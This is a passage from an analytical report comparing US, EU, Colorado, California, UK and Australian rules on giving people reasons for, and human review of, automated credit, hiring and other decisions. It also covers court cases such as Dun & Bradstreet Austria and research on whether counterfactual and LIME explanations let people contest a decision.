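A scorecard gives separate points for each factor, so the principal reasons for a refusal are easy to find. In a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, the effect of one factor may depend on many others, and the lender has to estimate how much each contributed. Some lenders might conclude that they cannot give specific reasons, or that the nearest item on a standard checklist is enough.

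The CFPB rejected both ideas in circulars, a form of published advice to the agencies that enforce consumer law. The CFPB (2023) later summarised the first, a June 2022 circular on complex algorithms, as confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use black-box models that make the reasons difficult to identify. In the second, released in September 2023, the CFPB (2023) advised that a lender using artificial intelligence could not rely on the checklist in the sample notices when none of the listed reasons was accurate.

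On 12 May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gave three grounds for the whole batch. The agency now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was cutting back enforcement, so it needed less guidance. And it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were not binding. The notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) repeated this for small businesses.

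The withdrawal did not change the legal duty. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the statutes, regulations and official commentary were left unchanged, and that the CFPB did not criticise the content of any particular document. NCLC is an advocacy group that was advising lawyers who sue lenders, so it had an interest in this reading, but the texts support it. ECOA requires specific reasons, and neither it nor Regulation B makes an exception for complicated models.

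The circular on checklists added little, because Appendix C already bars lenders from ticking the closest item if it is not the factor they used. For example, a lender that looks only at bank references must cite "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The 2022 circular was more useful because it explicitly applied the old duty to a new kind of model. A court can still adopt that circular's reasoning if persuaded by it.

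The loss of enforcement is more serious. The CFPB wrote that it would give low priority to cases against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal agencies and the states can bring cases, and applicants can sue under ECOA, but applicants who receive a vague or inaccurate notice will seldom know that it is inaccurate.

The same withdrawal included two documents directly relevant to the loan example. A 2021 CFPB opinion warned credit bureaus against matching records to people by name alone, a practice that could have put the namesake's missed payments in the applicant's file. A 2022 circular covered how thoroughly companies must investigate disputes. The FCRA's requirements on accuracy and disputes remain, but credit bureaus no longer have current CFPB advice on how to meet them in such cases.

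### Changes to Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026, but neither change appears to affect the notice. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the first rule, issued on 22 April, removed liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy disadvantages a group without adequate justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July (GAO, 2026). CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix C to Part 1002*, checked in late August, still includes the sample notices.

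The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers challenged the April rule in court on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists the changes they object to, which cover the same three subjects.

The rule does affect what an applicant can do with a reason. Suppose a notice cites a factor that disadvantages women and predicts repayment poorly. Before the change, she could have argued under Regulation B that the factor had an unjustified discriminatory effect. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not allow that argument, so she would have to show that the lender treated her differently because of her sex. A two-word reason would probably not help her show that.

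The second rule, issued on 1 May, removed the reasons for refusing an application from the data on small-business loans that lenders must report to the government. A small business can still obtain the reasons it was refused, but regulators will have less data for finding patterns across many refusals.

### A phone contract for ten euros

The main European case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court as CK. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by a credit-rating company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found that she was not creditworthy enough. After a long dispute, the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what the law entitled her to know.

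CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her this information. D&B went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more.

D&B lost in October 2019, when Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that it had breached the GDPR. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but this was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the prediction. The ruling became final, but D&B provided nothing further. When CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce it, the council refused, saying D&B had already done its duty.

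CK challenged the refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noted that the information D&B had given her, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good. But the operator had refused her because D&B's assessment found her not creditworthy enough for payments of €10 a month. The court saw clear signs that D&B's information was "contrary to the facts".

To decide what D&B should disclose, the court appointed an expert, who set out the minimum:

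- the personal data that D&B had processed to produce its factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, as when a company treats everyone in a certain age band alike.

This is far more than an American lender has to disclose. CK could have used it to recalculate her score. The expert thought she needed the formula to understand her profile or challenge it properly.

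### Other people's scores

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check whether the information was true, so D&B was to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, all calculated by the same rule. Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his advisory opinion to the Court of Justice before it ruled, writes that under the proposal D&B would disclose all the information on at least 25 comparable people, without anonymising it.

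One person's score is not enough to check D&B's claim of equal weighting. Suppose D&B rates people on three factors, multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. CK's values are 4, 6 and 2, and her score is 12. A weight of 1 on each factor would produce that score, but so would a weight of 3 on the first factor and 0 on the other two.

Using only her own case, CK could not tell these rules apart. A second person with values of 5, 1 and 3 would score 9 under equal weights and 15 under the other rule. If that person's real score was 15, the explanation D&B gave CK was false. Each further case makes it harder to invent a formula that fits them all.

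The other 25 people also have a right to privacy, so the Vienna court asked whether D&B could show their data only to an authority or a court, which would check the explanation on CK's behalf. It asked the same about D&B's trade secrets. De la Tour reports the court's concern that CK, who would not receive the details herself, might then be unable to challenge the decision.

The Vienna court argued that a right of access would be "meaningless and useless" if a company could satisfy it with incorrect information. The same problem arises under Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons, because the refused loan applicant cannot check that the lender gave payment history the most weight. CK's case came to light because the information so plainly contradicted the refusal. If D&B had given her a mediocre score and a plausible story about her address, she would have had little reason to suspect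 anything.

### What did the Court require?

The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. D&B had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The main purpose of this right was to let her express her point of view and contest the decision, which she could not do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

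The Court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. It held that a company must find a simple way to convey the criteria it relied on, however complex the calculation, and must at least let the person understand which of her data it used. Merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The withdrawn American circular of 2022 contained much the same conclusion, but the Court's interpretation binds courts and authorities across the EU.

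The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, such a counterfactual explanation might not alert the applicant to the missed payments. But the GDPR gives people a separate right to a copy of their personal data so that they can check it. A European applicant would probably find the false entries that way, whatever explanation she got.

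The Court also considered why D&B's information might have contradicted the refusal. If D&B had not given CK the profile it actually produced for the mobile operator, she was entitled to that profile and to an explanation of why it differed from the result D&B had given her.

It did not let her check the explanation for herself against other people's scores. When a company believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see.

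This prevents a company from deciding for itself that its secrets outweigh her rights, and a country from deciding so in advance for every case. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR did not permit such a rule. Someone independent of D&B would see the formula, though CK might still see very little of it.

That person would need to know that the formula D&B handed over was the one it had used on CK. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment against D&B, and a scoring company could revise its model many times in that time. A commitment published when D&B calculated the score would have prevented it from substituting a different formula later.

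A zero-knowledge proof could also have solved the privacy problem in the expert's proposal. If D&B had committed to its formula and to everyone's data and scores, it could have proved that the formula weighted the factors equally and produced every score, without revealing anyone's data to CK. "Equal weighting" is easy to define as a calculation, unlike a vaguer explanation, such as one saying that her address had counted "significantly".

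### When one company scores and another refuses

The mobile operator had refused CK, but she sought her explanation from D&B. She could do so partly because of an earlier judgment about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. In that case, a lender had refused a woman after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, and she wanted to know more about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret.

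In that case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. De la Tour summarises the ruling as applying when the score predicts a person's ability to meet payment commitments and another company draws strongly on it in deciding whether to give that person a contract. Otherwise the scoring company could have said that only the lender made a decision, while the lender might not have known how the score was calculated.

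American notices do not close this gap. Under the CFPB's sample wording, the lender tells the applicant that the credit bureau played no part in the decision and cannot give specific reasons for it. The applicant receives the key factors behind the bureau's score, but has no equivalent of CK's right to an explanation from the company that calculated the score.

Borrowers in the EU gained further rights on 20 November 2026, when the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) began to apply. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express her point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender should not be able to avoid its duties by having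 an employee approve whatever the model recommends.

The directive goes further than Regulation B for the loan applicant, because it lets her take the bank statements that prove she paid on time to the lender and ask it to reconsider. The lender doesn't have to change its decision, and her rights depend on how each country has written the directive into its own law. CK would probably not have benefited, because the directive's definition of credit generally excludes continuing services that people pay for as they receive them.

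### Would an attestation satisfy any of these rules?

An attestation alone would not satisfy any of them. For ECOA, the text of Regulation B is almost conclusive. A proof that the model returned 0.58 against a threshold of 0.60 tells the applicant that she did not achieve a qualifying score, and the regulation treats that answer as insufficient even if the lender can prove it. An auditor's certificate that the lender follows its own policies fails for a similar reason.

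The FCRA requires the lender to reveal particular facts, such as the name of the credit bureau and the score, so a proof that concealed them would not comply. Under the GDPR, a company cannot meet its duty just by handing over its formula, so proving something about a secret formula would hardly be enough. The Consumer Credit Directive now lets a consumer request human review, which no proof can provide.

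A lender could prove the reason it gives for a refusal. The methods in the American commentary are simple arithmetic, so the lender could commit to its scorecard and its table of averages, then prove that payment history was the factor on which the applicant fell furthest below people who had just passed. This would improve on an unsupported notice by giving the applicant evidence that the lender had not made the reason up. Regulation B does not require such evidence, but the lender would still have to state the reason openly.

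Such evidence could have helped CK. If D&B had committed to the assessment it sent the mobile operator, it could not have produced a valid proof that the same assessment gave her very good credit standing. But none of these laws requires a company to provide such a proof, and a company that was misleading people about their scores would be unlikely to volunteer one.

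## What do recent AI laws give people: proof, reasons or review?

Laws other than the lending rules apply to automated decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and public benefits. Some of the duties in these laws, such as duties to test a system or assess its impact, provide assurance about the system as a whole, but the people affected may never see the tests or assessments. Other duties give an affected person reasons or a review of her own case.

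| Law | Assurance about the system | Reasons for the person | Review of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | The principal reasons | Data correction and an appeal |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Documentation from the developer | A description of the decision and the system's role | Data correction and human review, within limits |
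| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | Impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| EU AI Act | Conformity assessments | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None, though people can complain to a regulator |
| California's regulations | Risk assessments | How the system used the person's data, and its output | An opt-out or a human appeal |
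| UK data protection law | Impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data | Information about the decision | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Australia's disclosure duty | None | A general description in a privacy policy | None |

### Colorado replaces its first AI act

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, which aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies that developed or used high-risk systems would have owed consumers a duty of reasonable care, and those using a system would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact. A person refused by such a system would have received the principal reasons and could have appealed, with human review where technically feasible.

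Governor Jared Polis signed the act but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The legislature replaced the act before its postponed start date of 30 June 2026, which "never went live", according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026). The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

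According to another law firm's summary, Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), the new act drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments, the duty of reasonable care and some detailed disclosures to consumers. Developers still have to document a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations for the companies that use it. But the act does not require anyone to test the system for bias or certify that it works. Existing discrimination law still applies to the system's decisions.

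Colorado therefore dropped most of the assurance requirements and kept much of what individuals could use. Lawmakers did this mainly in response to complaints about cost, so it is weak evidence that they thought risk assessments were useless.

### What a refused person receives

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas, including jobs, housing and lending. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

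A company must tell people that it uses such software, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the result is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to send her three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the part the software played in it;
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
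- an explanation of her rights to correct data and ask for a review.

This list does not expressly include reasons. An employer could write to a candidate that it rejected her and that its software ranked her, without saying why she ranked near the bottom. The legislature left the details to the attorney general, whose staff published draft rules in August 2026.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have filled this gap by requiring the description to include the principal reasons for the outcome. Under the draft, a company that cannot explain those reasons accurately does not comply, and it must also disclose any score among them. For example, a landlord who demanded a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have to give the tenant that number. According to the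 law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the draft went well beyond the statute.

Even so, the draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough reason, much as the federal lending rules do. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes an objection that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed with the department in October. A rejected job applicant who learns that the employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

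Federal law already requires the lender to send the refused loan applicant an adverse action notice, so she would not depend on Colorado's rules to learn the reasons for the refusal. The lender can add the Colorado information to that notice.

### What counts as meaningful human review?

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is unusually precise. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must also:

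- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the task;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

The reviewer can get this information without seeing source code, model weights or other trade secrets, and it should be enough in the loan example. A reviewer who knew that payment history was the main factor could compare the applicant's bank statements with the credit report and find the two false entries, without knowing how much each missed payment had lowered the estimate.

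The compromise works less well if the facts are true and the applicant objects to how the model weighed them. The reviewer could still override the refusal after looking at the evidence, but might not be able to tell whether the model had made a mistake that would affect other people.

A developer might also claim that the principal factors are a trade secret, as the German credit agency SCHUFA did with the factors behind its scores. But a reviewer who did not know those factors would not meet the definition, so the company using the software could hardly say it had offered a meaningful review.

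The disclosures to the applicant have less protection, because a company may leave trade secrets out if it tells her that it is withholding something. In the EU, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment requires a company to take a trade secret claim to a court or the data protection authority. In Colorado, the company decides first whether to withhold information, and under the act only the attorney general can dispute that decision.

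### Correcting the data but not the score

The right to correct false data does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so the loan applicant can ask the lender to remove the missed payments but not to replace 0.58 with 0.67. To get the loan, she also needs the lender to reconsider. Under the August draft, a lender that reconsidered after a correction would have had to repeat the decision with the correct data, which would produce 0.67 and an approval. Regulation B gives her no such right.

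The exclusion does more harm when the disputed item is itself a prediction. In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects a job applicant because of an inference about her socioeconomic status, drawn from where she lives and where she has worked. If those facts are true but the inference is false, she has nothing to correct and would have to ask for human review.

A revised draft of 6 October at least lets people find out their scores, because it treats a score as personal data that a company must disclose on request. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. One score would reveal little, but if a rule adds up three weighted factors, three people with suitable data could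 pool it with their scores and calculate all the weights.

### The "commercially reasonable" limit

A company has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act does not define the phrase. The August draft listed considerations such as how large the harm is, whether it is reversible, what a review would add and what it would cost. These resemble the three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, except that the company initially assesses how much procedure it owes.

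The draft put the burden of proof on the company. It also presumed that review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. That presumption probably would not cover a personal loan, so a lender could argue that reviewing small loans costs too much. The argument would be weak for this applicant, because checking two entries against her bank statements takes little time.

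### Can a check of the software count as a review?

Two examples in the August draft bear on whether an attestation could replace a review. In the first, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts that she will not pay the rent. The software counted violations of her rental agreement but lacked the information that an investigation had cleared her of some of them. According to the draft, reviewing the software would not be meaningful, because it would still lack that information. The reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

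In the second example, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout, is refused, and asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold. Under the draft, these checks are enough, and the reviewer does not have to examine the underlying evidence.

This comes close to accepting an attestation as a review. A cryptographic proof could do the same job, probably more reliably than an employee, but neither would detect that a namesake's debts had lowered the shopper's credit score. The example is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider available primary evidence and not default to the output. The example is easier to defend if the store first shows the shopper her data and she finds nothing wrong.

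Other parts of the August draft would have made it hard to rely on a proof alone. The draft required the response to the person to include reasons specific to the evidence, not just an account of the system's general logic, and it barred automated decision-making software from assisting in the review. Crenshaw complained that the October version of the review rule was still more prescriptive than the statute.

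### Who can enforce Colorado's act?

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties and consumer rights. An applicant whose lender ignores her request for a review cannot sue under the act, although she keeps any rights she has under other laws. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first financial year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190, assuming the work would need two-fifths of an additional full-time employee.

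Even this limited enforcement may not begin on time. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the 2024 act. The attorney general agreed to hold off, and a federal court ordered the office not to start any enforcement or investigation until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. As Davis Wright Tremaine point out, the order also applies to any replacement law from the same legislative session, and its wording covers violations that happen in the meantime. The suspension was still in place on 8 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). If it continues into January, companies will have a duty to provide reviews, but nobody will be able to enforce that duty under the act.

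Colorado's attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set 26 October as the hearing date and the deadline for public comments, unless the hearing ran longer. Business groups asked for more time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups, including EPIC, a privacy organisation, called for stronger rules. The department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw replied that this promise does not bind it. Applicants also have reason to worry about the promise, because careless reviews are seldom intentional and so may not be an enforcement priority.

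### Uber's automated suspensions

The GDPR has restricted automated decisions across the EU since 2018. Article 22 applies when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing an online credit application. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that Europe's data protection authorities have read the article as a prohibition with exceptions, not as a right that people must invoke. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

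A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every result without thinking. The authorities' guidelines require meaningful involvement, "not a token review".

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about its drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions. The decisions significantly affected drivers, who could not take rides or earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

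Uber used these systems between 2018 and 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The company strongly disagrees with the decision and plans to appeal. A spokesperson told Sterling (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that the company's policies include human reviews.

Uber could not have answered the authority's objection by proving that it had applied the same fraud rule to every driver. Such a proof might even have helped the authority, as evidence that software alone had made the decisions. The drivers lacked someone who could look at a suspicious trip and listen to their account of it.

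The case also shows how slowly a regulator can act. A French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, six years before the fine. A fine also does not compensate drivers for income they lost while their accounts were blocked.

### Who can ask for an explanation under the AI Act?

A company can avoid Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases. Suppose software ranks job candidates, and a recruiter studies the ranking and the candidates' CVs before rejecting most of them. The decision is not solely automated, but the employer has still relied on the software, so a rejected candidate could request an explanation under Article 86.

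The right applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

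Article 86 does not entitle the loan applicant to have anyone reconsider the decision. Its right to an explanation also applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right. She would therefore probably turn to the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

It is debatable when the right under Article 86 begins. Like most of the Act, the article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the obligations for listed high-risk systems until December 2027. A candidate could argue that the delay does not affect her, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations. The employer could reply that the right depends on a system being high-risk, so it cannot start before the rules that classify systems. Until a court or regulator decides, it would be unwise to count on the right before December 2027.

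### California, the United Kingdom and Australia

California's regulations on automated decisions, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares with Colorado's act in *A view from DC*, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only to decisions made without human involvement. A decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer understands the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result.

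Involving the same reviewer would not necessarily exempt a decision from Colorado's act. The October draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision maker looked at the software's output and reached a matching result. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer and an accurate system will often agree. The objection is reasonable, but a company can rebut the presumption with evidence that its reviewer examined the case independently.

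A person covered by California's rules can learn how the system processed her information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must also let her opt out of the automated decision or give her an appeal to someone who can overturn it. An opt-out is an unusual remedy because people have to choose it before they know whether the software would get their case wrong.

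The United Kingdom has made it easier to automate decisions but kept the means of challenging them. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter restrictions when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

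Australia's new duty, which begins on 10 December 2026, gives individuals much less. Organisations covered by the country's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their software uses for decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decision it makes or substantially helps to make. The refused loan applicant could read the policy and learn that the lender uses software to assess loans, but not why it refused her application.

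### Does any law accept proof in place of reasons or review?

None of these laws lets a company answer a request for reasons with only a cryptographic proof or an auditor's certificate. Colorado's 2024 act did let a company that had found and corrected a violation defend itself against enforcement by showing that it followed a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2026 act has no such defence.

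California comes closer to letting assurance replace review. A business that uses software only to assess how well people would perform, for an admission or hiring decision, does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The exception does not require a certificate, but an employer relying on it would want evidence that the software works, which an audit could provide.

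The software misread the job applicant's twelve years of experience as two. She could ask how it had processed her information and might then discover the error. California's privacy law would also let her request a correction. But if the software generally worked without unlawful discrimination, the exception would apply, and the regulations would not require the employer to give her an appeal.

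## Does an explanation give grounds to overturn a decision?

The Court of Justice held that people need an explanation mainly so that they can contest a decision. It suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind cannot enable people to contest a decision. They prove that some widely used methods, even in favourable conditions, show only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near a person's case, not whether the decision about her is wrong.

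### Three senses of a correct decision

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call a lending decision normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own principles, which need not be morally good.

Nobody knows in advance who will repay, so the lender relies on probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with data x will repay. A decision is epistemically correct if the lender approves when p(x) is above a threshold τ and refuses otherwise. In practice, the lender approves when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of p and x̃ is the data on file. The decision can be wrong because p̂ differs from p or because x̃ differs from x.

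In the namesake's case, the actual decision is a refusal. If the model's estimates are accurate, the epistemically correct decision is approval, because p(x) is 0.67. The normatively correct decision is unknown, because nobody can tell whether she would repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error, which give progressively weaker grounds for changing a decision:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can reveal it |
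|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether she would repay | Facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender misjudged what her true data warrant | False data on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some set of data close to hers | A surprising counterfactual explanation or Anchor |
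| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some set of data close to hers | A surprising LIME explanation |

If the applicant's data are correct, an epistemically wrong decision about her is also a model error close to her, because her own case counts as close. The converse does not hold, since an error close to her may concern only somebody else. If her data are false, a wrong decision about her does not imply a model error close to her. In the namesake's case, the model may be accurate for every possible applicant, so a search for its errors could find nothing even though the refusal was wrong.

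### What a surprising explanation shows

Suppose an explanation shows that a loan applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. She may reasonably object that this is backwards. The legal scholars Selbst and Barocas suggested in 2018 that people could contest decisions by comparing an explanation with their own sense of how such decisions should work. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three versions of this idea. In each, they assume that the person's intuition is correct, which is generous because intuitions about probability are often wrong.

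One version uses counterfactual explanations. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on public data about 1,000 German borrowers. It refused someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. A difference of 38 should hardly matter, so the two requests deserve the same decision. The model must therefore be wrong about one of them, but the error could be approving the larger request rather than refusing the smaller one. No sensible lender would have used this model, because it was right 68 per cent of the time, while approving everybody would have been right 70 per cent.

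Another version uses LIME, a method that runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a case and fits a linear formula to the results, giving each factor a weight. If higher income never makes repayment less likely, but LIME gives income a negative weight, then some of the model's estimates near this case must be wrong. This follows only if the formula's average squared error is smaller than the variance that the negative weight produces. Even then, every decision may still be right. If a model estimates a repayment probability of 0.80 for someone whose true probability is 0.70, the estimate is wrong, but a lender with a threshold of 0.60 is right to approve the loan.

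The last version uses Anchors, which are sets of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases. In the German data, one Anchor combined a particular current-account status with a loan of more than 31 months, and the model refused all 83 borrowers in its training data who met both conditions. Freiesleben and colleagues suppose that people with a certain savings status should get loans of that length. Ten of the 83 had that status, so the model was wrong about those ten. A refused applicant without that savings status cannot conclude that the model was also wrong about her. If she has it, the refusal was a mistake, but she could have worked that out from the savings rule without the Anchor.

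### Two refusals with the same explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues also construct an artificial lender for which every quantity is known. Each applicant has a number, x, between 0 and 1, which is also her true probability of repaying. The lender should approve everyone above the threshold of 0.50. But its model estimates the probability as 2x for people below 0.50 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. These estimates peak in the middle, so the lender approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75.

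| x (true probability) | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | Approve |

An applicant refused a loan at 0.20 learns that she would have got it at 0.26. She rightly objects that such a small difference should not matter, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26, and correcting it would not get her a loan. Another applicant, refused at 0.80, learns that she would have got the loan at 0.74. The difference is just as small, but this time the refusal is the mistake. Both applicants received an estimate of 0.40 and a counterfactual 0.06 away, so neither can tell from the explanation whether she has a good case.

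A more faithful explanation, meaning one that describes the model more accurately, would not help the applicants. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores explanation methods on properties the Act calls for, and methods with strong faithfulness and robustness repeatedly rank near the top. The counterfactuals at 0.26 and 0.74 are perfectly faithful, but the applicants need to know whether the model is accurate about them.

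The proofs cover only three methods and three kinds of intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to have the same weakness but have not proved it. The results are also about accuracy, but people can object to a decision on other grounds. For example, someone refused a loan because of her race could contest the refusal even if the model had correctly predicted that she would default.

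### When equally good models disagree

The first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues propose could justify a reversal is predictive multiplicity, which means that models built from the same data perform equally well overall but lead to different decisions about the same person. This can happen because developers make many choices when they build a model. Some reflect knowledge of lending, but others are conventional or arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the training process.

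Suppose a nurse applies to the same lender, which refuses her, and every entry in her file is correct. The lender then builds 20 models by the process that produced the one it uses, varying only these choices at random. All 20 meet its performance standard, but 7 approve her and 13 refuse her. The estimated chance that a model drawn from this process decides wrongly about her is at least 0.35, and the proof takes one line:

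Sixty-five per cent of the models refuse her the loan and 35 per cent approve it, so at least 35 per cent are wrong whichever decision is correct.

In general, the chance of a wrong decision is at least the smaller of the two shares. This lower bound is highest, at 0.50, when the models split evenly.

This is about drawing a model, but the lender has already drawn one, and it refused her. If refusal is correct, that model is right about her, and only models the lender is not using are wrong. If approval is correct, the lender's model is wrong. The split between the 20 models does not show which decision is correct, so it would be a mistake to tell the nurse that her refusal has a 35 per cent chance of being wrong. The argument also assumes that the lender has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others.

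The figure is also rough, because with only 20 models, the share of all such models that would approve her could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 59 per cent. More models would narrow this range. The lender would also have to draw the models at random, without looking at her data, or it could pick ones that agreed with the refusal.

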